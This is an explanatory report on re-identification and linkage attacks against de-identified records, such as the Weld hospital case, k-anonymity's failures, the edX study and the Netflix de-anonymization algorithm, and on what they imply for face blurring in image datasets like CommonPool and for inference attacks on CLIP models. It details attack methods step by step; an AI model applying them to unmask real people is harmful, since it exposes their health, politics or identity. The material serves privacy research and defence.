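# Re-identification attacks on de-identified data and what they imply for blurring faces in AI training images

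## What de-identified data, linkage attacks and face blurring are

De-identification means removing or altering details in data so that nobody can readily identify the people it describes. Hospitals and statistical agencies do this to records before releasing them, and some builders of image collections now do something similar by blurring faces. Suppose a shop posts a picture of its bicycles online, and a woman walking past is in the frame. A program collecting AI training data copies the picture's web address and the attached text. Another program blurs the woman's face, and a model then trains on the result along with a very large number of other pictures. Could someone still work out who she is, or learn something about her from the model? Researchers have asked the same question about written records since the 1990s and have repeatedly found that deleting names protects people less than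 it appears to.

Bystanders like her are common. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the faces in the ImageNet challenge set, a standard collection of 1.4 million photographs for training and testing object recognition. Only 3 of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet 17 percent of the images contained at least one face, for a total of 562,626 faces. Many belonged to people sitting on the chairs, walking the dogs or drinking the beer that the photographs were labeled for.

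### Records and linkage

The terms used here come from work on tables of records. A *direct identifier*, such as a name or a social security number, identifies a person on its own. A *quasi-identifier*, such as a birth date, does not identify a person on its own but can when combined with others, such as a postcode. *Re-identification* is working out which person a de-identified record or image describes. A *linkage attack* re-identifies people by matching de-identified data with other data that includes names. *Auxiliary data* is whatever the attacker already knows or can look up about those people.

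The table below adds invented values to an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published guidance on de-identifying government datasets in 2023. A clinic deletes its patients' names and medical numbers and releases the first three columns. The fourth column is an appointment list that the attacker obtained elsewhere.

| Room | Time | Test result | Name in the appointment list |
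|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9:10 | Negative | A. Moreau |
| 4 | 9:40 | Positive | B. Okafor |
| 7 | 9:40 | Negative | (no entry) |

Two of the records list room 4 and two list 9:40, but only one lists both. Room and time are therefore quasi-identifiers. The attacker looks up room 4 at 9:40, finds B. Okafor, and learns her test result. The patient in room 7 stays unnamed only because the attacker's list is incomplete.

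The clinic cannot find out whether such a list exists. For that reason, NIST advises against the word "anonymization", which suggests that the process cannot be reversed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had described the underlying mistake two decades earlier in *k-anonymity* (2002). She wrote that organisations commonly removed names, addresses and telephone numbers and assumed the data was anonymous because it looked anonymous, although in most cases the remaining details could still be used to identify people.

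In *SoK*, a review of 94 attacks on datasets, Powar and Beresford (2023) judge the strength of a linkage by how many people fit all the facts the attacker has assembled and how confident the attacker can be that those facts concern the same person. In the clinic example, exactly one person fits. The attacker's confidence depends on how accurate the appointment list is, so it drops if patients often swap slots.

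The same scheme applies to faces. Powar and Beresford point out that someone who recognises an acquaintance in the street is matching a face against a private dataset, their memory of which face belongs to whom. A photograph is in this sense a record. The face works much like a name for anyone who has something to match it with, and the clothes, companions and place are quasi-identifiers. Blurring the face resembles deleting the name column while leaving the rest of the record in place.

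In this report, re-identification means identifying the person in a de-identified record or image. In computer vision, "person re-identification" usually means finding the same person in footage from different cameras, whether or not anyone knows who the person is.

### How software finds, recognises and hides faces

A *face detector* is a program that finds faces in an image and draws a box around each, but does not identify them. Recognition takes a second program, which turns each detected face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Developers train this program so that two photographs of the same person have closer embeddings than photographs of different people. To name an unknown face, the program compares its embedding with those of a *gallery*, a set of face images with names attached, and reports the closest match. The gallery is the attacker's auxiliary data. This method poses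 little risk to someone who appears in no gallery, but a company's staff page could serve as one.

CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains on pairs of images and captions. It learns to give an image and its own caption similar embeddings, and mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. A user can then give it a new image and several candidate captions, and pick the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's, without training the model for those particular categories. If the candidates are people's names, this becomes a form of face recognition, although nobody built CLIP for that purpose.

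*Face obfuscation* is any change meant to hide a face in an image. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) defines the usual aim as stopping both recognition programs and human viewers from identifying the subject, while keeping whatever else the application needs usable. The paper treats hiding the face as one part of a larger task, because body shape and gait can also identify a person.

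The two oldest methods both average pixels. *Gaussian blurring* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour at distance r gets a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so nearer pixels count more, and σ, the radius of the blur, sets how far the averaging reaches. As σ increases, fine detail such as the edge of an eyelid disappears before broad areas of light and dark do. *Pixelation* divides the face into square blocks and fills each block with its average colour. A face 64 pixels square, divided into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, goes from 4,096 pixel values to 64. Covering the face with a plain patch removes all the information under it, whereas blurring removes only some. Yang and colleagues note that only experiments can settle how well either method protects people.

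### CommonPool, from web crawl to trained model

DataComp CommonPool shows how blurring works at the scale of the web. Researchers released this collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs in April 2023 for a competition in choosing training data for CLIP models. Companies often keep their training data secret, but CommonPool's builders published their whole procedure, and Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited the result in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The procedure has the following steps.

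1. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, archives copies of web pages. The curators took its snapshots from 2014 to 2022.
2. From these they extracted the addresses of images, together with the alt-text, the description that a site attaches to an image for blind users. The alt-text serves as the caption.
3. They downloaded the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion.
4. They discarded images and captions that automatic filters flagged as sexual or toxic. They also ran a face detector called SCRFD and stored the coordinates of every box it drew.
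5. They removed pictures that also appear in the tests for the finished models, and kept 12.8 billion pairs.
6. They published a table with one row per pair, giving the image's address, the caption and further details, among them the face boxes. They did not publish the images.
7. A user runs the accompanying script, which fetches each image from the site that hosts it and blurs the boxed faces as it saves the copy.
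8. The user selects some of the pairs and trains a model on them.

Participants in the DataComp competition choose only which image-caption pairs to train on. DataComp fixes the model design and training settings for each of four pool sizes, which range from 12.8 million pairs to the full 12.8 billion. The largest pool needs 450 terabytes of disk space, according to the competition's instructions.

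For step 7 the script follows a recipe from Yang and colleagues. It enlarges each face box on every side by a tenth of the box's diagonal. Then it makes a mask M, which has the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 everywhere else. It blurs both the photograph I and the mask, using a radius equal to a tenth of the largest diagonal among the boxes in that picture, and mixes the two versions of the photograph:

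I_new = M_blurred · I_blurred + (1 − M_blurred) · I

The final image shows the blurred photograph where the blurred mask is close to 1 and the original where it is close to 0. In between, one fades into the other, which avoids a hard edge around the face.

Yang and colleagues tied the radius to the largest box so that the largest face would blur enough, but this can leave much of the original image showing in smaller faces, which tend to belong to bystanders. Suppose a portrait has a face box with a diagonal of 200 pixels, and a passer-by in the background, well away from it, has a face in a box 20 pixels square. The radius is then 20 pixels, and blurring spreads the passer-by's small patch of mask so thinly that its value at the centre of her face is only about 0.23. The finished picture at that point is about 77 percent original. A face 20 pixels wide holds little detail, but the same proportions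 give the same mixture at any resolution.

Whether faces are blurred also depends on the user. CommonPool's script blurs them by default, but Hong and colleagues report that anyone can easily switch this off. The underlying download tool does not blur by default. Its documentation, *Easily turn a set of image urls to an image dataset*, explains that it blurs only if the user names the table column that holds the boxes. Someone who runs the tool directly on CommonPool's table without doing so gets every face unblurred. Hong and colleagues also observe that the boxes show any user where to cut out a face in each picture. Blurring changes only the user's copy, and the table still links to the original photograph for as long as it stays online.

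Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets. The curators meant the datasets for academic research, but the table's licence permits commercial use, and outsiders cannot tell which commercial models, if any, have trained on CommonPool. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection from the same web archive. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained these image generators on parts of LAION-5B.

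### Three things an attacker might want

An attacker targeting the woman in the bicycle photograph could have one of several quite different goals, and a measure that stops one attack may have no effect on another.

The most direct aim is to name the person in a dataset image, which is re-identification in the same sense as in the clinic table. The attacker has the picture, its caption and its web address, and looks for auxiliary data to match them with, such as a gallery of faces or a dated post about a visit to that street. Face blurring mainly addresses this aim. It disrupts the match between the face in the user's copy and the gallery, but leaves the caption and background unchanged. Naming this particular woman is also harder than naming anybody at all, because an attacker who will accept anyone can search billions of pictures for the easy cases.

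An attacker may instead want to learn whether a person was in the training data. This requires access to the trained model, but not to the dataset. Researchers distinguish two versions of the attack, though their definitions vary. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) uses the term *membership inference attack* for testing whether a model was trained on specific images that the attacker already has. An *identity inference attack* tests whether it was trained on any images of a given person. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues proposed this second attack for models like CLIP in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022). The attacker gives the model photographs of the person and has it match them to a name from a long list. If the match is correct, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data, assuming the model could not otherwise have connected the face with the name. Hintersdorf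 and colleagues report very high accuracy in experiments on CLIP. They also suggest that people could use the test to prove that a developer had trained on their pictures without permission. But the test only works if the model has learned to connect the person's name with their appearance. If the only picture of the bystander has a caption about bicycles, she could be in the data without the test showing it.

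The remaining aim is to have a model recognise or depict the person. The attacker might use a CLIP model to name the person in a new, unblurred photograph, or prompt an image generator for a likeness. This attacker doesn't need to know whether a given picture was in the dataset. The risk depends on what the model learned from all the pictures of the person in the data, so blurring one photograph well offers little protection if others show the face. Some faces in CommonPool are certainly still visible, since Hong and colleagues estimate that its detector missed real human faces in at least 100 million images.

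## How matched records led to k-anonymity and why k-anonymity fails

### The governor's hospital record

The best-known linkage attack used medical records from Massachusetts. The state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, held nearly a hundred details about each medical visit by some 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names but included each patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex.

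Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details for every voter, along with a name and address. William Weld, the governor at the time, lived in Cambridge. Sweeney found six people on the list with his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She could now link his name to a hospital record that included diagnoses and prescriptions.

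*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why ZIP code, birth date and sex are often enough to identify someone. The Cambridge voter list covered two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays, which makes 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87 percent of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, probably had a combination that nobody else shared.

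Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got a lower figure. He took the number of men and women of each age in every ZIP code area from the 2000 census. The census does not publish birthdays, so he assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If n people share a sex, a ZIP code and a birth year, the expected number who have their birthday to themselves is

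f(n) = n · (364/365)^(n−1)

because each of the other n−1 people misses a given day with probability 364/365. In a group of 50, about 87 percent of people are alone on their birthday. In a group of 1,000, as in a student district, about 6 percent are. Adding up such groups over the whole country gave Golle the following shares of people who are unique.

| Birthday known to | Unique with sex and county | Unique with sex and ZIP code |
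|---|---|---|
| The day | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| The month | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| The year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Golle's method gave 61 percent for 1990, the year Sweeney had studied. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected that part of it came from the 1990 census, whose full count did not break the population down by ZIP code. By either figure, most Americans were unique on these three details.

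A particular match can still be wrong, however. The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) objected in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list covered only 54,805 of about 99,000 Cambridge residents. An unregistered man with Weld's birthday and ZIP code would also have fitted the hospital record. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. With n = 174, the formula above gives a 62 percent chance that no one else had Weld's birthday. With 150 men, the chance is 66 percent. Barth-Jones therefore put the risk of a wrong match at about 35 percent.

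That figure is too high because it counts all the men of Weld's age as possible matches. Sweeney knew from the list that no other registered man matched, so only an unregistered man could have. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35 percent of the city's adults were not on the list. If the same share holds for men of 50, some 60 were unregistered, and the chance that at least one of them had Weld's birthday is about 15 percent. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since an attacker with an incomplete list cannot be certain of a match.

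Barth-Jones also argues that the voter list was unnecessary. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital admitted him, what tests he had and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have used those facts to find his record. His case was unusually easy because few patients make the news. But if this account is right, a date and a diagnosis were enough to identify Weld, and few data publishers would think to make those details less specific.

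Coarser data helps against attacks that rely on demographics. In Golle's table, replacing the full birth date with the year cuts the share of people who are unique from 63 percent to 0.2 percent. Publishers can now follow a standard in US health privacy rules that limits them to the year of birth and, usually, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones reports a 2011 government test in which statisticians tried to match about 15,000 patient records, de-identified to that standard, with a commercial database. The hospital system checked their matches and found that two were correct.

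### Hiding each person in a group of k

Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati turned this kind of coarsening into a rule that a publisher can check. Let Q be the set of columns that an attacker could match with outside data. A table is *k-anonymous* with respect to Q if every record matches at least k−1 other records in every column of Q. The table then divides into groups of at least k records with identical values in Q. An attacker who knows only a person's values in Q can find that person's group but cannot tell which record in it is theirs.

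Publishers reach k-anonymity in two ways. *Generalisation* replaces a value with a broader one, such as an exact age with a ten-year range. *Suppression* deletes a value or a whole record. The following example uses seven invented clinic records, with age and ZIP code as the quasi-identifiers and a target of k = 3.

| Record | Age | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 02138 | Diabetes |
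| 2 | 34 | 02141 | Diabetes |
| 3 | 38 | 02139 | Diabetes |
| 4 | 52 | 02138 | Asthma |
| 5 | 55 | 02142 | Asthma |
| 6 | 57 | 02141 | Broken leg |
| 7 | 84 | 02139 | Gout |

Every record starts out unique. Rounding ages to decades puts three patients in their thirties and three in their fifties, but their ZIP codes still differ. Removing the last digit leaves 0213* and 0214*, and each age group contains both. Removing another digit makes all the ZIP codes 021**. Record 7 still matches no other record. An age band wide enough to include it with others would make everyone else's age less precise too, so the clinic suppresses it. The remaining six records form two groups of three.

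| Records | Age | ZIP code | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30–39 | 021** | Diabetes, diabetes, diabetes |
| 4, 5, 6 | 50–59 | 021** | Asthma, asthma, broken leg |

The clinic must also drop the record numbers and shuffle the rows. Sweeney points out that if two releases of the same data keep the same order, anyone can match them row by row.

### Learning the diagnosis without finding the record

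The released table is k-anonymous, but it still exposes people. Suppose a neighbour knows that the woman next door is 34, lives in 02141 and went to this clinic. Three records fit her, and all three patients have diabetes, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis without learning which record is hers. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would be possible by chance alone. If 60,000 records are in groups of five, and there are three equally common conditions unrelated to the other columns, all five members of a group share a condition with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. That gives about 148 such groups, containing about 740 people.

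The patients in their fifties are vulnerable to a *background-knowledge attack*. A colleague of the 55-year-old man knows that he visited the clinic and has seen him walking normally all month, so the colleague can rule out the broken leg and conclude that he has asthma. Coarsening ages and ZIP codes further within the group would not have prevented this, because the colleague didn't use them to tell the three records apart.

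Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *ℓ-diversity* as a fix. Every group must contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive column, which in the simplest reading means ℓ different diagnoses. The clinic can reach ℓ = 2 by keeping more of the ZIP code and less of the age.

| Records | Age | ZIP code | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 30–59 | 0213* | Diabetes, diabetes, asthma |
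| 2, 5, 6 | 30–59 | 0214* | Diabetes, asthma, broken leg |

The woman of 34 could now have any of three conditions, but researchers can no longer see that all the diabetes patients were in their thirties. The protection against background knowledge also has a fixed limit. An attacker needs ℓ−1 facts such as "he does not have asthma" to narrow the options to one diagnosis, so with ℓ = 2 one such fact can be enough.

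A stricter version of the rule accounts for groups in which some diagnoses are more common than others. It requires −Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ for every group, where p(s) is the share of the group with diagnosis s. The left side is the entropy, which grows as the shares become more equal. The second group above satisfies this rule for ℓ up to 3, but the first, with its two-to-one split, satisfies it only up to about 1.9.

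An attacker can still learn about a person from a diverse group. Suppose 1 percent of a hospital's patients have HIV, and a group of four contains two of them. The group is 2-diverse by either version of the rule because its two values are equally common. Yet someone who finds a neighbour in it can raise their estimate that the neighbour has HIV from 1 percent to 50 percent. A later rule, *t-closeness*, limits this shift by requiring the distribution of the sensitive column in each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. If the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each value's share in the group and in the table, grouping the clinic's patients by age gives 1/2 and grouping them by ZIP code gives 1/6. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table. Knowing a neighbour's group would then reveal nothing more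 about the neighbour's diagnosis than the whole table does, but researchers could not learn how diagnosis varies with age or place either.

### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

All of these rules apply to one table at a time. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish a k-anonymous table. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited both hospitals. The four records that match her in the first table show heart disease, AIDS and two viral infections. The six that match her in the second show AIDS, influenza, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that Alice has it. This works even though the tables met their targets of k = 4 and k = 6 and each group contained several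 diagnoses.

To see how often this works, Ganta and colleagues tested it on two sets of census records, one with 30,162 people and one with 70,187. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, de-identified the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5, intersecting the groups revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in the smaller set and about 60 percent in the larger. The larger set had 247 occupation categories and the smaller had 14, which probably made it rarer for two groups in the larger set to share an occupation by chance. The attack narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60 percent of people in the smaller set and around 95 percent in the larger.

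Raising k made the attack less successful. Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness did too, but many people remained exposed and the data became much coarser. In the larger set, groups with k = 10 held about 45 people on average. Requiring ℓ = 5 as well raised that to about 450, and t = 0.4 raised it to about 1,300. The experiments favour the attacker by assuming that the attacker can always tell which group the target belongs to. For one method, which publishes group averages instead of ranges, a simple guess was right about 70 percent of the time.

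Sweeney had recognized that a single publisher's releases could be combined to identify people. She advised treating every column already released as a quasi-identifier in later releases, or building later releases from the first. Two hospitals that do not know each other's plans cannot follow this advice. Ganta and colleagues turn instead to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result and gives a guarantee that still holds after other releases.

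### Too many details to hide, or to list

The clinic's records had two quasi-identifiers. In 2005 the computer scientist Charu Aggarwal showed that k-anonymity breaks down when records have many. With enough columns, even the two most similar records differ in many of them, so making them identical means generalising almost everything. A publisher then has to give up either most of the information or the anonymity.

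Adding columns to a dataset quickly makes people unique. If a million people have yes-or-no columns that are each an independent coin toss, ten columns give 1,024 combinations, with about a thousand people in each. With twenty columns, there are slightly more combinations than people, and 38 percent of the people are unique. With thirty, 99.9 percent are. Real columns are related to one another, so uniqueness grows more slowly, but real records can also have far more columns. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, note that 33 such yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person among everyone alive. In 2008, the two had re-identified Netflix subscribers from their film ratings. They write that coarsening a few attributes no longer protects people when a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations about each person, such as the websites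 they browsed or the places they visited.

A publisher must list the quasi-identifiers before coarsening them. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the data holder can identify which of its columns may also appear in outside data. She concedes that the holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and suggests relying on contracts and policies in those cases. Years later she told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination found in both a de-identified and an identified dataset can be used to re-identify people, whether or not it is demographic.

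### The edX students

In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) tested the assumption on student records from edX, the online learning platform of Harvard and MIT. The universities wanted to share the records without breaking the federal law on student privacy. Specialists in statistics and computer science oversaw the work, and lawyers advised on it. The universities published records of 476,532 students in 16 courses with k = 5, and also required at least two different grades in each group. They treated gender, birth year, country, enrolment and the number of forum posts as quasi-identifiers for each course separately, and also checked the set of courses each student had taken.

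When Cohen combined these details, as an attacker would, 33,925 students (7.1 percent) were unique. Many students had left their gender or birth year blank, which makes some of those matches ambiguous, but 9,125 were unique even when Cohen let a blank stand for any value. Twenty students had enrolled in all 16 courses, and any of them could have singled out 120 classmates by counting forum posts. The two-hospital problem occurred here within a single release, because each course was safe only on its own.

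The experts had also left education level and course certificates off their lists. edX was working with the careers site LinkedIn to let people display those certificates on their profiles. A profile shows the courses someone finished, and the edX data also included the ones they didn't finish. Of the 16,224 students with at least one certificate, 732 had a unique combination of certificates, gender, birth year, location and education, even allowing for blanks. Of those 732 students, 333 had failed to complete a course.

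Cohen tried the attack on 135 students whose certificates, alone or with one demographic detail, were unique in the dataset. Cohen bought a month's recruiter subscription to LinkedIn for $119.95 and searched by hand, counting a profile as a match only if it listed exactly the same certificates and agreed with the student's demographic details. The search found three students, each of whom had dropped a course. Cohen is roughly 90 to 95 percent confident in these matches but never confirmed them, because the university's ethics board forbade contact with the students. After the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted version.

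Three out of 135 is a low yield. The method could only find people who listed all their certificates on a LinkedIn profile that Cohen could open, much as Sweeney's could only find registered voters. The result shows that careful publishers can suffer such attacks too, though it does not measure how many students a determined attacker could name.

### When every column counts as identifying

A publisher who cannot tell which columns are identifying could treat them all as identifying, including diagnosis. That would leave no separate sensitive column, so ℓ-diversity and t-closeness would reduce to k-anonymity. Cohen proved that data published this way can still be unsafe, contrary to what defenders of the method had assumed.

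The attack exploits minimal generalisation, which Samarati and Sweeney had presented as a strength. Their 1998 abstract, on Data Privacy Lab's *De-identification Project* page, describes it as distorting the data no more than k-anonymity requires. An attacker who knows that a publisher used this method can recover finer values from the coarser ones. Cohen calls this *downcoding*. In the first released version of the clinic table, for example, the three patients in their thirties have the ZIP code 021**. If all three had lived in 0213*, a minimal method would have published that, so at least one lived elsewhere. For the same reason, they did not all live in 0214*.

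Such inferences add up when the data has many columns. Cohen constructs data in which records form tight clusters with an occasional outlier, and proves that an attacker can almost always narrow the values in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of the records. The attacker needs to know the data's general distribution but nothing about any particular person. In a second construction, with more contrived data, the attacker can recover every column of every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The attacker can also use the recovered values to write descriptions that each fit exactly one record.

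These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that a typical hospital table is one. They also apply only to minimal methods. Cohen knows of no freely available de-identification program that guarantees minimality, and did not try the attack on any. The proofs do show that treating every attribute as a quasi-identifier is not a reliable fallback, because whether k-anonymity then protects anyone depends on how the data is distributed, which is not part of its definition.

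### The assumptions, put as tests for images

k-anonymity protects people only under certain conditions, and each of them has a counterpart for photographs with blurred faces.

1. **The publisher can list the identifying details.** For a table these are columns. For a photograph, the test is to hide the face and see whether anyone can name the person from the rest.
2. **Other people share those details.** Blurring a face does not put its owner in a group of k, because nobody makes the remaining details match anyone else's. What matters is how many people would fit everything that is still visible.
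3. **The coarse value conceals the original.** A blurred face is a coarse version of a sharp one, as 021** is of 02138. Researchers can test this by comparing blurred faces with a gallery and counting the correct matches.
4. **The rule covers every record.** A program can check a table row by row. For images, researchers have to measure the share of faces that the detector misses.
5. **No other release shows the same people.** Sweeney's model gives each person one record in one table. For images, the test is whether an attacker can find the same person elsewhere with the face showing.
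6. **Hiding which record is someone's also hides the facts about them.** The woman of 34 lost her secret although nobody found her row. For images, the equivalent test is whether a trained model reveals something about a person even when no one can point to that person's picture in the training data.

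## The Netflix study and the dispute over how far it generalises

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. To let outsiders compete, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005. Each record had an ID number instead of a name and a list of films, each with a rating of one to five stars and a date. The records had no birth dates or postcodes that could have been made coarser.

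Netflix told contestants that it had removed all identifying information. It added that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find them reliably, because it had released only a small sample and had altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested this claim. The sample covered about an eighth of Netflix's roughly 4 million subscribers. To check for alterations, Narayanan and Shmatikov asked some acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of them in the release. One record differed from the original in at most 1 rating out of 306, and the other in at most 5 out of 229.

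### Records with few neighbours

The release can be laid out as a table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film. Nearly all the cells are empty, because even keen viewers rate only a small fraction of the thousands of films. Each row is a record r, and its filled cells are its *support*, written supp(r).

To compare two people's ratings of the same film, Narayanan and Shmatikov use a similarity of 1 if both the stars and the dates agree within chosen limits, and 0 otherwise. For two whole records, the similarity is

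Sim(r₁, r₂) = Σ Sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / |supp(r₁) ∪ supp(r₂)|

The numerator is the number of films on which the two people agree, and the denominator is the number that at least one of them rated. Suppose one person rated 40 films and another rated 60, with 20 in common, and they agree on 10 of those. They rated 80 different films between them, so their similarity is 10/80, or 0.125.

A dataset is *sparse* if few of its records closely resemble any other. Formally, it is (ε, δ)-sparse if at most a fraction δ of its records have a similarity above ε to any other record. Most Netflix subscribers' records had no similarity above 0.5 to any other, even when the comparison used only which films each person had rated and ignored stars and dates.

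In sparse data, a handful of facts can be enough to find someone. Suppose no other record agrees with the target's on more than a tenth of her ratings, and the attacker knows eight of those ratings, picked at random. Any given stranger's record then matches all eight with a probability of at most (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. With 480,189 records, the chance that even one stranger matches is below half a percent. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a general result of this kind. In simplified form, an attacker needs about

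m = log(N/q) / log(1/s)

known ratings, where N is the number of records, s is the largest share of the target's ratings on which any other record agrees, and q is the acceptable chance of a false match. Because N appears inside a logarithm, a bigger crowd gives little extra cover. If s is one tenth, ten times as many subscribers would cost the attacker only one more rating.

### Finding the record

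The calculation above assumes that everything the attacker knows is correct. The algorithm Narayanan and Shmatikov ran on the Netflix data tolerates mistakes and has three steps.

1. **Score every record.** For each film i in the attacker's notes, compare the notes (aux) with the candidate record r′, and add up the results: Score(aux, r′) = Σ wt(i) · Sim(auxᵢ, r′ᵢ).
2. **Give rare films more weight.** The weight is wt(i) = 1 / log |supp(i)|, where |supp(i)| is the number of subscribers who rated film i. Agreement on an obscure film says more about who someone is than agreement on a hit.
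3. **Accept the best record only if it is well clear of the second best.** Divide the gap between the two highest scores by σ, the standard deviation of all the scores. If (max − max₂)/σ is below a set margin, report no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov set the margin, which they call the *eccentricity*, at 1.5.

Suppose a man wants to find a colleague's record. She has told him about three films, and he has noted roughly when she rated each one and how many stars she gave it. The table shows the scores for three invented records. A film's weight is added to a record's score if the record's star rating for that film matches his notes and its date is within 14 days of the one he noted. The weights use base-10 logarithms, but any base leads to the same decision.

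| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit comedy | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| War drama | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Documentary about bees | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Record B is hers. It scores nothing for the comedy because he wrote down four stars and she gave it three. Records A and B each match on two films, but B scores higher because one of its matches is the documentary, which few people rated. Its lead is 0.30 and the standard deviation of the three totals is 0.26. The ratio of about 1.2 is too low for the algorithm to report a match.

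A week later she mentions another documentary that only 100 subscribers rated, and only record B matches. The totals are now 0.53, 1.33 and 0.20. Record B leads the next-highest total by 0.80, and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the ratio is about 1.7, which exceeds the required margin. He can now read every other rating in her record. With only three records the ratio cannot exceed about 2.1, but in a dataset the size of Netflix's it can be far higher.

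For the Netflix experiments, Narayanan and Shmatikov replaced the all-or-nothing comparison with a score that decreases gradually as the difference between ratings or dates grows, so close matches still counted.

### How much the attacker has to know

In the main experiments, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a record from the release, gave the algorithm a few of that record's ratings with errors added, and checked whether it could find the record. The results depended on what the attacker knew.

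| Ratings in the attacker's notes | Stars | Dates | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, of which 2 may be completely wrong | Exact for the rest | Within 14 days | 99% |
| 2, both correct | Exact | Within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 for films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong | Exact for the rest | Unknown | 84% |

For the 32 percent of people whom two ratings did not single out, the attacker needed on average about three more bits of information to identify them, which is like choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Without any ratings, the attacker would have needed 19 bits. In some tests, knowing roughly how many films someone had rated, even if the number was off by half, more than doubled the chance of success. The last row's restriction to less popular films is not very demanding, since 80 percent of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top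 500.

Netflix had argued that releasing only a sample of its records protected people, because the best-fitting record may belong to a stranger if the target's own was left out. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the algorithm again. The algorithm usually found the target's record when it was present and returned no match when it was absent. The margin in step 3 makes this possible, because a stranger's record rarely fits much better than all the others.

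These percentages apply to an attacker who already has good information about someone in the release. They fit the case of the man with the talkative colleague fairly well, but they do not measure how many subscribers a stranger could identify by searching the web.

### The IMDb test

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real auxiliary data from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. IMDb's terms of service restrict automated copying, so they collected ratings from only a few dozen users. They did not know which of these users, if any, were in the Netflix release.

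The algorithm found two matches, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the other users. One match relied mainly on star ratings and the other mainly on dates. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody confirmed that the records belonged to these two people. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the test a proof of concept and say it implies nothing about the share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

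One of the two had much more in his Netflix record than in his public ratings, including strong opinions on political documentaries and ratings of films about Jesus and about gay life. He had not chosen to publish these ratings, which people could use to guess, rightly or wrongly, at his politics, religion or sexuality. After the match, if he opens an account elsewhere under a false name and mentions a few of the same films, anyone with the Netflix data can connect that account to him too.

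### Phones and payments

Other kinds of behaviour are just as distinctive. De Montjoye and colleagues reported in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95 percent of people in a set of mobile phone records. In 2015, de Montjoye and others found that a small number of purchases can also single out people in credit card data.

The figure for phones varies from place to place. In records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, and more points raised that only to about 80 percent. People are slightly harder to single out in larger datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* used three months of call records from a million people. Three points singled out 98 percent of people in a sample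 of 100,000 and 93 percent in the full million, a slow decline that one would expect from the logarithm in the Netflix formula. With only two points, the share in the full million was 69 percent.

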